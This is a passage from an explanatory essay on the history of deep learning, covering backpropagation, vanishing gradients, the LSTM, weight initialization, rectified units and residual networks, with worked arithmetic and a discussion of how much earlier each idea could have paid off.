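# The pivotal ideas of deep learning, and what would have changed had they come earlier

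## What it means to ask whether an idea could have come earlier

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers on large collections of examples. Engineers use it to recognize speech and faces, translate, predict the shapes of proteins and build chatbots. It rests on a few central ideas, some of them old. A version of the main training algorithm existed by 1970, yet Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a computer science student at Princeton who left a lecture in 2008 thinking that neural networks were a backwater. Other ideas came into general use within a year or two of first publication.

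Because these gaps differ so much in length, we can ask how much sooner the results would have come if researchers had had one of these ideas ten years earlier. Any answer is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one thing in the past been different. In some cases the answer is probably "not at all", and explaining why requires a few terms.

### Networks, training and compute

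A neural network is a large formula made of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and usually a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which are learned from examples rather than set by hand. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. It starts with random weights, so its first answers are no better than guesses. Training adjusts the parameters slightly, image after image, so that the network gives the correct digit a higher probability.

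To know which way to nudge the parameters, training needs a number to reduce, called the loss. The smallest possible network has a single parameter *w* and multiplies its input by it. Suppose *w* starts at 1 and the only training example has input 2 and desired output 6. The output is then 2, which misses by 4, and if the loss is the square of the miss, it is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at this point as −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Moving *w* against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size brings *w* to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the loss to 0.64. A second step brings *w* to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. The answer here is plainly 3, but the procedure is the same for a billion parameters, when nobody can see the answer in advance. Training finds the slope for every parameter, moves them all a little, and repeats. For a language model, the loss measures how badly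 the network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A rule of thumb puts it at 6 × *N* × *D*, for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Finding the slopes afterwards takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, so *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, multiplies those two operations by three to get six. *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to a list of recent open models. Llama-3.2-1B, with one billion parameters and nine trillion training tokens, comes to 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, and Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴. By the same rule, the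 two steps of the toy example take about 12 FLOP.

### The compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare ideas by the scores they improve, because ten points on a mathematics test and a slightly lower loss on newspaper text have no common scale. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes converting both into training compute. The method compares a model trained the old way with compute *C* to one that uses the same *C* and the new method, then estimates the larger compute *C′* that the old way would have needed to do equally well. The ratio *C′*/*C* is the compute-equivalent gain. If the improved model performs like an old-style model with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

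The definition can also be expressed as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the old method reaches a certain loss with 10²⁰ FLOP and a new method reaches it with half that, the new method has a gain of 2. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes such a halving as a doubling of "effective compute". The laboratory can train as if it had twice as many machines, without buying any.

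The unit is convenient but has several weaknesses that matter for any argument about history. One is that the gain depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated that further training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts improved results as much as using about 5 times the compute on science and engineering benchmarks, and more than 67 times on mathematical ones. They took their numbers from other people's published results and often could give only a lower bound. The larger figure does not show that cleaning the data made the model as good overall as one with 67 times the compute.

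The gain can also depend on how much compute one has to begin with. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write it as a function *f*(*C*), chosen so that the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the old method with compute *C*. What that function looks like follows from how the loss falls as compute grows. Leave aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, and suppose that the rest falls as *aC*^(−α) for the old method and as *bC*^(−β) for the new one. Setting the two equal at matching performance gives

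$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If α and β are the same, the power of *C* drops out and the gain is constant. If β is a quarter larger than α, the power is 0.2, and every 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the gain by ten. Such a gain is scale-dependent, and the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind today's language models, seems to have one. An idea that came ten years earlier would have run on smaller computers, where a scale-dependent gain is smaller, so the gain measured on a large modern training run would overstate its effect at the earlier date.

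Multiplying the gains from separate ideas can also overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of improvements one at a time, and the product of the individual gains was a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, an older type of language network. The same improvements together gave a factor of 7.9, presumably because some of them fixed the same problem.

The unit cannot measure some ideas at all. A network with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot learn the rule "one or the other but not both", however long it trains. The old method would never catch up, so there is no *C′* to divide by. This is roughly the situation with training hidden layers (those between input and output), so the unit fits the oldest ideas in the field worst.

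Converting even a well-measured gain from a factor into a number of years requires a rate of progress, and that rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, while the estimates that Epoch AI collected range from a factor of 1.1 per year to a factor of 300.

### Three dates for one idea

People who argue about whether an idea was ahead of its time often confuse three dates. The statement date is when someone first stated the idea. The viability date is when the idea could first have produced useful results, given the compute, data and software of the day. The replacement date is when someone else would have found it if its discoverer had done something else.

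The three dates can be far apart, as an invented example shows. In 1975 an engineer writes a memo on how to identify a tune that someone hums into a telephone, by comparing it with 100,000 stored recordings. The method is sound, but storing that many recordings costs too much until 1998, when a service using the method opens. In 1990 a second engineer, who has never seen the memo, publishes the same method. The statement date is 1975, the replacement date 1990 and the payoff date 1998. The service would still have opened in 1998 if the memo had been written in 1955 or never written, because only cheaper storage could have made it possible sooner.

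If instead nobody had thought of the method until 2005, and the second engineer had reached it in 2008, the idea would have been the limiting input, because storage had been ready since 1998. Having the idea earlier could have brought the result forward by up to seven years, while losing the first engineer would have delayed it by only three. How much we would have gained from having the idea sooner is a different question from how much we owe the person who had it, and the second amount is often smaller.

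In general, an idea produces results on the payoff date or the date when people who could use it know of it, whichever is later. This rule is simple enough to apply to real cases, with two reservations. First, an idea in a memo that nobody reads hardly counts as known, so the date of knowledge has to be the date when the idea reached the right people. Second, the payoff date depends partly on the idea itself. If a telephone company had believed in the memo in 1975, it might have paid someone to build the storage before 1998. One can mostly only guess how strong that effect is.

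The evidence for the three dates also differs in quality. Documents more or less settle the statement date. The best evidence for the payoff date is a retraining experiment, in which someone rebuilds an old system with later methods, data or hardware to see which of them made the difference. Almost the only evidence for the replacement date is independent discovery. If several people found the same thing within a few years, the field would probably have found it soon without any one of them.

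### Choosing the cases

The eight cases are ideas that are still used in current systems or in building them, and whose first statement and first major practical success can both be dated. Five concern how networks are built and trained: backpropagation, which calculates how the error changes with each weight; careful initialization together with rectified units, which let networks with many layers train from scratch; skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged; convolution, which applies the same small set of weights across an image; and attention, the transformer's central operation. The other three concern language models: pretraining them on general text, scaling up that pretraining, and reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers.

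This list is biased because it includes only ideas that lasted. In the 2000s, for example, the restricted Boltzmann machine was an important tool for training deep networks. Researchers used it to train a network one layer at a time before adjusting the whole. Other methods later did the same job, and it fell out of use. Leaving out such substitutes makes progress look more dependent on particular ideas than it was.

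Citation counts would have given a somewhat different list. In 2025 the journal *Nature* ranked the most-cited papers published since 2000, using the median of five databases. Victoria Bela, in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*, reported that the paper on residual networks, which made skip connections standard, came first. The transformer paper came seventh, and the paper on AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in 2012, came eighth, according to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*. The ranking may be imprecise, since counts for the top paper ranged from 103,756 to 254,074 depending on the database. A larger problem is that citations don't reliably measure the importance of an idea. A 2015 review article that summarizes deep learning for other scientists ranked sixteenth. The 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular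 is too old for the ranking, and people who use backpropagation through a software library have little reason to cite it anyway. A high count is good evidence that many people used a paper, but no evidence that they would have waited long for a substitute.

A landmark paper can owe much of its success to things other than its ideas. In Communications of the ACM, the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik called the AlexNet paper the most impactful in machine learning and computer vision over a five-year period, but he gave much of the credit to large labeled datasets and to graphics chips developed for video games.

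Prizes have other distortions. The 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, went to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. ACM (2019), the society that gives the award, listed backpropagation, convolutional networks and a form of attention among their accomplishments. Those three cover a good part of the eight cases. But a prize goes to a few people for a body of work, so it would probably not recognize a decision to spend more on training, which may have mattered as much as any algorithm.

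The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics is a stranger guide. John Hopfield received it for a network that stores and restores patterns, and Hinton for the Boltzmann machine, which learns what typical examples of its data look like. Both borrow from the physics of magnets, as one would expect of a physics prize. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) says that the Boltzmann machine was "initially of limited use" and that Hinton and his 1986 coauthors "reinvented" backpropagation. It never mentions the transformer, which is a large omission for a history of what made present systems possible.

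Researchers' own lists are often more detailed, and they reflect who made them. The Bau Lab, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, keeps a list of the field's "greatest hits" that starts in 1943 and includes research on the frog's eye and on single neurons in human patients that respond to pictures of Halle Berry. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group produced the LSTM, arranged his timeline, *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), around his own system.

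Schmidhuber is also the most persistent critic of how the prizes have assigned credit. According to Fortune (2024), he was among those who objected that the Nobel passed over Paul Werbos and Shun-ichi Amari. *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, by the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, likewise names several people who developed backpropagation before Hinton. Schmidhuber's *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* traces the "Hopfield network" to a learning network that Amari described in 1972, and traces rectified units and the convolutional architecture to Kunihiko Fukushima's work in 1969 and 1979, respectively.

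Who deserves credit is a separate question from when the ideas could have paid off, but the dispute provides useful evidence. Each earlier inventor the critics identify moves an idea's statement date back. If the later inventors worked independently, that also suggests the replacement date was close, so any single discoverer made less difference. Finding an earlier inventor does not move the payoff date. Schmidhuber himself notes that when Amari and a student trained a multilayer network in the 1960s, computing cost billions of times more than it does today.

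## Backpropagation, found several times between 1970 and 1986

When a network has only one layer of adjustable weights, every weight acts directly on the output, so it is easy to work out how much each one contributed to an error. A weight further back affects the output only through other units, and the training examples give no correct values for hidden units. Backpropagation solves this problem by starting at the loss and working backward, layer by layer, to calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. At least five people or groups worked it out between 1970 and 1986, and others had come close before them.

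### How one backward pass finds every slope

The network in this example again has input 2 and desired output 6, but now it has a hidden unit in the middle. The hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight *w*₁ and replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit multiplies the hidden unit's output by *w*₂. The weights start at *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 1.5. The forward pass is the calculation from input to output. Here the hidden unit produces 2, the output unit produces 3, and the squared difference from the desired output is 9.

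The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus, by which rates of change multiply along a path. If B moves three times as fast as A, and C twice as fast as B, then C moves six times as fast as A. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (3 − 6) = −6. The output is *w*₂ times the hidden value of 2, so the slope for *w*₂ is −6 × 2 = −12. The slope for the hidden value is −6 × 1.5 = −9. The hidden unit passes positive numbers on unchanged, which contributes a factor of 1. Since *w*₁ multiplies an input of 2, the slope for *w*₁ is −9 × 1 × 2 = −18.

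The update then moves each weight against its slope. If the step is a hundredth of the slope's size, *w*₁ becomes 1.18 and *w*₂ becomes 1.62. The output rises to 3.82 and the loss falls from 9 to 4.74.

In a larger network a hidden unit usually feeds several others, and its share of the blame is a sum over all of them. Write δ for the slope of the loss with respect to a unit's total input *z*, *f*′ for the slope of the unit's fixed function, and *w*ₖⱼ for the weight from unit *j* to unit *k*. Then

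$$\delta_j = f'(z_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

The slope of the error with respect to any weight is the δ of the unit that weight feeds, multiplied by the value that came in along the connection. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) points out that the whole backward pass has to finish before any weight changes, because the errors travel back through the old weights.

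The rule of thumb for training compute counts the backward pass as twice the forward pass because each weight takes part in two multiplications on the way back, one to get its own slope and one to send the error further back. That ratio stays the same however large the network is. The obvious alternative is to change one weight slightly, run the network again and measure the change in the loss. Raising *w*₁ from 1 to 1.001 lowers the loss from 9 to about 8.982, which gives the same slope of about −18, but finding the slope for *w*₂ takes another run. This is manageable for two weights, but NETtalk, a well-known network of 1986 that learned to pronounce English, had 18,629, so the method would have needed 18,629 extra forward passes for each example.

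According to *backstory of backpropagation*, an essay that draws on interviews with most of the people involved, Marvin Minsky of MIT once built an unpublished "jitters" learning machine that estimated one slope per cycle by changing one quantity at a time. It learned so badly that it put him off the approach.

### Hidden layers in the 1960s

The formula above depends on *f*′, which was a problem for the units most researchers used in the 1960s. These units output 1 if their total input passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. The slope of such a step is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Every weight behind the unit therefore gets a slope of zero, so training cannot change it. The remedy was to replace the step with a smooth S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. If the unit's output is *o*, the slope of the standard sigmoid is *o*(1 − *o*).

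Without that change, people found ways to train part of a network. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the perceptron in the 1950s, wired his first layer at random, froze it and trained only the second. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff at Stanford trained the first layer and kept the second fixed. In 1962 Rosenblatt described a "back-propagating error correction procedure", but it used rules of thumb to guess what the hidden units should have done, and he had no theory of how well it would work. Widrow later said that his group had badly wanted something like backpropagation. The essay on the algorithm's backstory attributes the long delay mainly to bad luck and to the belief that real neurons either fire or don't, though its author is still puzzled by it.

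Others trained hidden layers successfully. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) credits the first success to Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who worked in Soviet Ukraine. From 1965 they grew networks one layer at a time, fitted each layer by regression, and used separate data to prune the units that didn't help. By 1971 they had a network with eight layers. But the early layers were fixed before the later ones were added, so they could not adapt to them. In 1967 Shun-ichi Amari proposed training all the layers together by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps down the slope of the error. He and his student Saito did so in a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, and it learned to separate patterns that no single layer can separate. Although Schmidhuber is keen to credit Amari, he rates backpropagation as generally more efficient.

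### What "Perceptrons" proved

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what Rosenblatt's machines could compute. They analyzed a network in which each fixed unit takes input from a small part of an image, and one output unit computes a weighted sum of their outputs. They restricted the units to small parts deliberately, and their theorems depend on that restriction. They proved that the network can tell whether the number of black pixels is odd or even only if at least one fixed unit takes input from the entire image. For an image of two pixels, this is the problem of "one or the other but not both". They also proved that to tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some unit must take input from a number of pixels that grows without limit as the image gets larger.

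A single hidden unit solves the two-pixel case. It switches on only when both pixels are black, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. The output unit otherwise adds up the pixels and switches on above 0.5, so it responds to one black pixel but not to none or two. Researchers knew by 1961 that extra layers could solve problems like this, but they didn't know how a network could learn the weights. Minsky and Papert proved nothing about that question. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem.

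Olazaran interviewed many of the participants, and his chronology doesn't fit very well with the usual story that *Perceptrons* "caused most people to give up on neural nets entirely," a few holdouts aside (MIT Technology Review, *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?*, 2017). A group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped work on neural networks when its funding ran out in 1966. Widrow had moved on to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone lines. Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research, which gave grants of 40,000 or 50,000 dollars. The military research agency ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it favored symbolic AI, the rival approach in which programs follow rules to manipulate explicit symbols. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. A rule that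 military research must serve a military need then reduced the funding he had, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

The book may still deserve some blame. Many of its arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s, so they could have done harm before it was published, and Minsky and Papert admitted that they wanted to stop money and effort from going into such machines. Olazaran calls the book the last push, and in a later article traces the official version, in which the book showed that the whole approach had to be abandoned, to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy. *Perceptrons* probably did more to keep researchers from entering the field than to drive them out of it. Even that applies mainly to the United States. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, among others, continued their work through the 1970s.

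### From Linnainmaa to Rumelhart

Control engineers were already using the mathematics. Henry Kelley, for example, calculated in 1960 how to steer a system over time by passing derivatives back from each stage to the one before. According to *Who invented backpropagation?*, a post on the history, these engineers left out links that skip over stages and the computation that could be saved when most links are missing, though these refinements may have seemed obvious to them.

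Seppo Linnainmaa of Helsinki supplied the general version in 1970. Griewank (2012) reports in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the idea came to Linnainmaa on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long computation, which depends on how strongly each intermediate number affects the final one. His algorithm, now called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, works for any chain of smooth operations. But he did not mention neural networks, and he wrote it up in a master's thesis in Finnish, with no English article until 1976.

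Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. By his own account, he proposed the method to his committee around 1971, with smooth units in place of step functions. The committee first doubted that it would work and later found it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He also took it to Minsky, who turned him away. Such recollections deserve some caution, but Minsky confirmed the meeting to Olazaran without being asked about it, and said he hadn't considered the idea practical. Werbos got his degree in 1974 by applying the method, under the name "dynamic feedback", to a political scientist's model of nationalism. He had the algorithm, a working program and the right application in mind, but no trained neural network to show anyone and almost no readers. In a paper for a 1981 conference, published in 1982, he wrote openly about using the method for networks of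 parallel units.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, reached the same result in 1982 by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single layer. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told him it wouldn't work, because the hidden units would all stay alike (random starting weights prevent this) and because training would get stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes the loss worse although better solutions exist elsewhere. Rumelhart himself was lukewarm about it and spoke about another method at a meeting in 1983. Hinton spent more than a year on Boltzmann machines before he came back to backpropagation. He asked about ten students for a volunteer to program it, and when they all refused, he did it himself in a weekend. Unlike the earlier publications, those of 1986 by Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams included worked demonstrations in which hidden units learned useful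 features, and they had an audience ready for them. They did not cite Linnainmaa or Werbos. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had developed similar methods by 1985, apparently independently.

Werbos believes that the idea reached Rumelhart's group through him. He told Olazaran that the mathematician Charles Smith reviewed his 1981 paper and then went to a foundation that helped fund the group's work. He also remembered a party at which a stranger had already heard of a way to get all the derivatives in one pass, but said he was accusing nobody of plagiarism. Rumelhart flatly denied any influence and said he hadn't heard of Werbos until well after the work came out. Olazaran leaves this as an allegation, which seems right, since a shared funder is weak evidence that the group got the algorithm from Werbos. The backstory essay credits Werbos with "paternity" as well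 as priority, but its interviews don't show how the idea got from him to Rumelhart.

Schmidhuber complains instead that Linnainmaa published the method first and that those who republished it in the 1980s failed to cite him, even in later surveys. Rumelhart conceded that "maybe we should have done better scholarship" but said they hadn't known there was anything to find. He thought there had been at least three independent discoveries. LeCun, who could have made a claim of his own, wrote in 1988 that the algorithm was older than its use in neural networks but that nobody should overlook the importance of the 1986 work. These positions are more compatible than the tone of the dispute suggests. Linnainmaa has the best claim to the general algorithm and Werbos to its intended use in neural networks, while Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams got people to use it.

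### If the 1986 paper had appeared in 1970

Papert, who wrote *Perceptrons* with Minsky, said that the experiments of 1986 "could have been done in 1970 with ease". But Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, since the method typically took 100,000 repetitions.

Papert was clearly right about the published demonstrations. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a tiny network on the two-pixel problem in 2,232 presentations. A network for the odd-or-even problem with four inputs needed 45,200. It had about 25 weights and thresholds. At six operations for each per presentation, training took about 7 million operations. A good laboratory computer of 1970 could do roughly 100,000 operations a second, so it could have finished in a minute or two.

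NETtalk is a better test, because it did something people might want. Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained it on 1,024 words. After 50,000 training cycles it was right 95 percent of the time on those words and 78 percent on new text from the same speaker. If a cycle means one letter, the training took about 6 × 18,629 × 50,000, or 5.6 billion, operations. It ran for 12 hours on a VAX, a common laboratory machine, at about 130,000 operations a second. That is not much faster than the 1970 machine, which could have done the job in about a day with no other users. The fastest computer of 1970, the CDC 7600, performed on the order of 10 million operations a second and would have needed about ten minutes. By 1985 the fastest, the Cray-2, could perform more than a billion operations a second.

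The price of computing changed more than its speed. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. Serious Science gives a factor of 10,000 between the 1960s and the 1980s, which is the same rate, tenfold every five years, so it adds little independent support. On the cheapest machines of each date, a computation that took 12 hours in 1985 would have cost as much in 1970 as 12,000 hours, or 500 days, of 1985 machine time. Researchers also need many runs, because they have to try many settings before anything works. A reader commenting on the essay *the perceptron controversy* argues similarly that someone could have built special-purpose hardware decades earlier, but the silicon would have been unaffordable.

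The available data would also have limited the size of the problems. Somebody could have typed 1,024 words and their pronunciations onto punched cards, and Rosenblatt's machine already took in images from a grid of 20 by 20 photocells. A network with 400 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs has about 8,200 weights. Training it with twenty passes through 1,000 hand-labeled letters would have taken about a billion operations, or roughly three hours on the laboratory machine. So a 1970 paper could have led to small character readers, forecasting models like the one Werbos built, and perhaps a crude NETtalk. Large collections of labeled photographs or recorded speech did not exist, and computers could not have handled them if they had. Even NETtalk performed worse than DECtalk, a rule-based product of the same period.

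It is harder to say whether anyone would have paid attention. Werbos brought the method to Minsky within about two years of *Perceptrons*, and nothing came of it. Papert said that anyone wanting to work on backpropagation in those years wouldn't have gotten much funding. But Werbos had only an argument, with no trained networks to show. A paper that solved the odd-or-even problem a year after the book appeared would have answered Minsky and Papert with one of their own examples, and it might well have kept some people in the field. They could then have run into the next obstacles sooner, such as slopes that shrink to almost nothing in networks with many layers. That might have saved some years of research in the 1970s and 1980s. The large successes would not have come anything like 16 years earlier, since the boom of 2012 came 26 years after the algorithm became famous.

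Without Rumelhart, the field would still have had Parker's and LeCun's versions by 1985, and progress might have been delayed by a year or two. If Werbos is right that the idea reached Rumelhart by word of mouth, Rumelhart's discovery was not independent, but this gives little reason to doubt that LeCun's, in France, was. The people who trained networks that others wanted to copy mattered more than any single discoverer. They were probably also harder to replace, because nobody did that work for most of the 1970s even though the algorithm existed.

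## Making networks with many layers trainable: initialization, rectified units and skip connections

Backpropagation calculates a slope for every weight, but in a network with many layers, the slopes for the early layers can be too small to be useful. As the error signal travels back through the network, each layer multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of a unit's fixed function. For the sigmoid, that slope is at most 0.25. If the weights are about 1, ten layers shrink the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth, of its original size. The last layer then learns quickly, while the first layer's weights hardly change from their random starting values.

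### The vanishing gradient

Sepp Hochreiter worked this out in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. He was studying recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their own state back in. Training such a network on a sequence of 100 steps is like training a 100-layer network whose layers all share the same weights, so the problem is especially severe in recurrent networks.

In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter later explained in English why the obvious remedies, larger weights and larger training steps, don't work. With sigmoid units, the factor for one step can exceed 1 only if the weight is larger than 4. But a large weight tends to push the unit's output close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. With a weight of 10 and an input of 1, the slope is about 0.000045 and the factor is about 0.00045.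 Larger training steps don't help because they speed up the late layers as much as the early ones. If the factors do exceed 1, the signal grows exponentially and the weights swing back and forth.

One test required a network to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. With an older training method, networks succeeded at a delay of 4 steps in up to 78 percent of trials. At 10 steps they failed every time, even after training on five million sequences. Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues published an analysis very similar to Hochreiter's in 1994, so the field would probably have had the diagnosis within about three years without him.

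### An additive memory

The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, introduced, gets rid of the repeated shrinking. Its memory cell adds new information to what it already holds:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here *s* is the content of the cell, *g* is the new information, and *i* is a number between 0 and 1. The old content carries over with a weight of 1 and passes through no sigmoid, so each step back in time multiplies the error signal by 1, leaving it at full strength even after a thousand steps.

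The number *i* comes from an input gate, which has its own learned weights and controls how much new information enters the cell. An output gate controls when the rest of the network can use the cell's content. Guo-Zheng Sun and colleagues had tried the addition without gates in 1993, but later inputs kept disturbing what the network had stored. On the test with the first symbol, the LSTM learned to handle a delay of 100 steps in every trial, after about 5,000 training sequences. On a harder version with a delay of 1,000 steps, it needed about 49,000.

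### Training one layer at a time

In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh's *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* gave the best-known answer for ordinary networks, which have no memory. It showed how to train one layer at a time, so that no error signal has to cross a stack of untrained layers.

Each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has visible units that hold the data, hidden units, and connections only between the two groups. An image on the visible units turns on some hidden units, the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the image, and the reconstruction turns on hidden units again. Each weight then changes in proportion to how often its two units were on together for the image minus how often they were for the reconstruction. This requires no labels. Once the layer has learned, its weights stay fixed and its hidden units supply the data for the next layer. Finally,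 backpropagation adjusts the whole stack using labeled examples. By then the lower layers detect useful features, so it matters less that their slopes are small.

In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton used the method on TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings. Their error rate in recognizing speech sounds was 23.0 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for the best earlier system. The general idea was older. Schmidhuber had pretrained a stack of recurrent networks without labels in 1991, but his work had much less influence.

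### Better starting weights and better units

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked why deep networks did so badly without pretraining. Part of the answer was a common rule for choosing the random starting weights. A unit with *n* inputs adds up *n* products, so its layer multiplies the variance of the signal by *n* times the variance of the weights. The same holds on the way back if the layers are equally wide. The usual rule drew each weight evenly from between −1/√*n* and 1/√*n*, which makes that product one third. Ten layers then cut the variance by a factor of about 59,000, and the typical size of the signal by 243, before the units' own slopes do any damage. Glorot and Bengio proposed the range

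$$\pm\sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}}}$$

where the two numbers are the sizes of the layers that the weights connect. If the layers are equally wide, this keeps the variance constant, and the whole improvement consists of multiplying the old starting weights by about 1.7.

They tested it on networks with five hidden layers that had to name the triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in computer-generated images. With sigmoid units the error was 82.6 percent, not much better than guessing among the nine possible answers. Switching to the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve centered on zero with a slope of up to 1, lowered the error to 27.2 percent, and adding the new starting weights lowered it to 15.6 percent. The new weights helped much less on real images, lowering the error from 1.76 to 1.64 percent on handwritten digits and from 55.9 to 52.9 percent on small color photographs.

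Rectified units deal with the other factor, the slope. They turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so the slope is 1 for every active unit and the error signal passes through without shrinking. Fukushima had used them by 1969. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot et al. found that networks of these units could reach their best performance without pretraining when given plenty of labeled examples.

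Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, adjusts the size of the training steps for each weight separately. It keeps a running average of the weight's slope and another of the squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with a steady slope of one millionth therefore moves about as far as one with a slope of 1. Glorot and Bengio had already tried ways of choosing a separate step size for each weight, including one from 1998, but these helped less than the better starting weights did.

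Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales each unit's input to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. Good starting weights keep the signal at a reasonable size when training begins, and batch normalization keeps it there as the weights change.

Dropout, from 2012, reduces overfitting and has little to do with vanishing gradients. An overfitted network does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. For each training example, dropout switches off a random half of the hidden units. The finished network uses all of them, with their outgoing weights halved, which roughly averages the predictions of a huge number of smaller networks. Schmidhuber points to a forerunner from the 1980s and 1990s, the stochastic delta rule.

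### Residual networks

By 2015 these methods had made it possible to train networks with a few dozen layers, and another problem appeared. Beyond a certain depth, adding layers made networks worse even on their own training examples, so overfitting could not be the cause. This is odd, because the extra layers could simply copy their input and leave the result as it was. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, concluded that training has trouble finding even that solution. They therefore built the copying in. Every two or three layers, a skip connection adds the input of the block to its output:

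$$y = F(x) + x$$

The layers in the block compute *F*, which only has to be a correction to *x*. If *x* needs no correction, training can push the layers' weights toward zero.

The group compared networks with and without skip connections on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 categories. Both kinds had the same number of parameters and needed almost the same amount of computation. The numbers are the percentage of validation images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

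| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

Skip connections sped up the training of an 18-layer network but made almost no difference to its final error. In a 34-layer network, they lowered the error by 3.5 percentage points. With 152 layers the error fell to 21.4 percent, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. Adding layers did not always help, however. On a smaller set of photographs, a network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty but did worse on new images than one with 110.

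The group thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause of the plain networks' trouble, even though skip connections would also help with that problem by giving the error signal a path along which nothing shrinks it. Their plain networks used batch normalization, and they checked that the error signals going back through them had a healthy size. Training three times as long didn't help. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but didn't explain why.

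### Who originated skip connections

Seven months before the residual paper, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had presented a similar design based on the LSTM. The longer version, *Training Very Deep Networks*, gives the general form as

$$y = H(x)\,T(x) + x\,C(x)$$

where *H* is an ordinary layer, and *T* and *C* are gates that control how much of the transformed signal and how much of the original to pass on. At the start of training the gates mostly let the original through.

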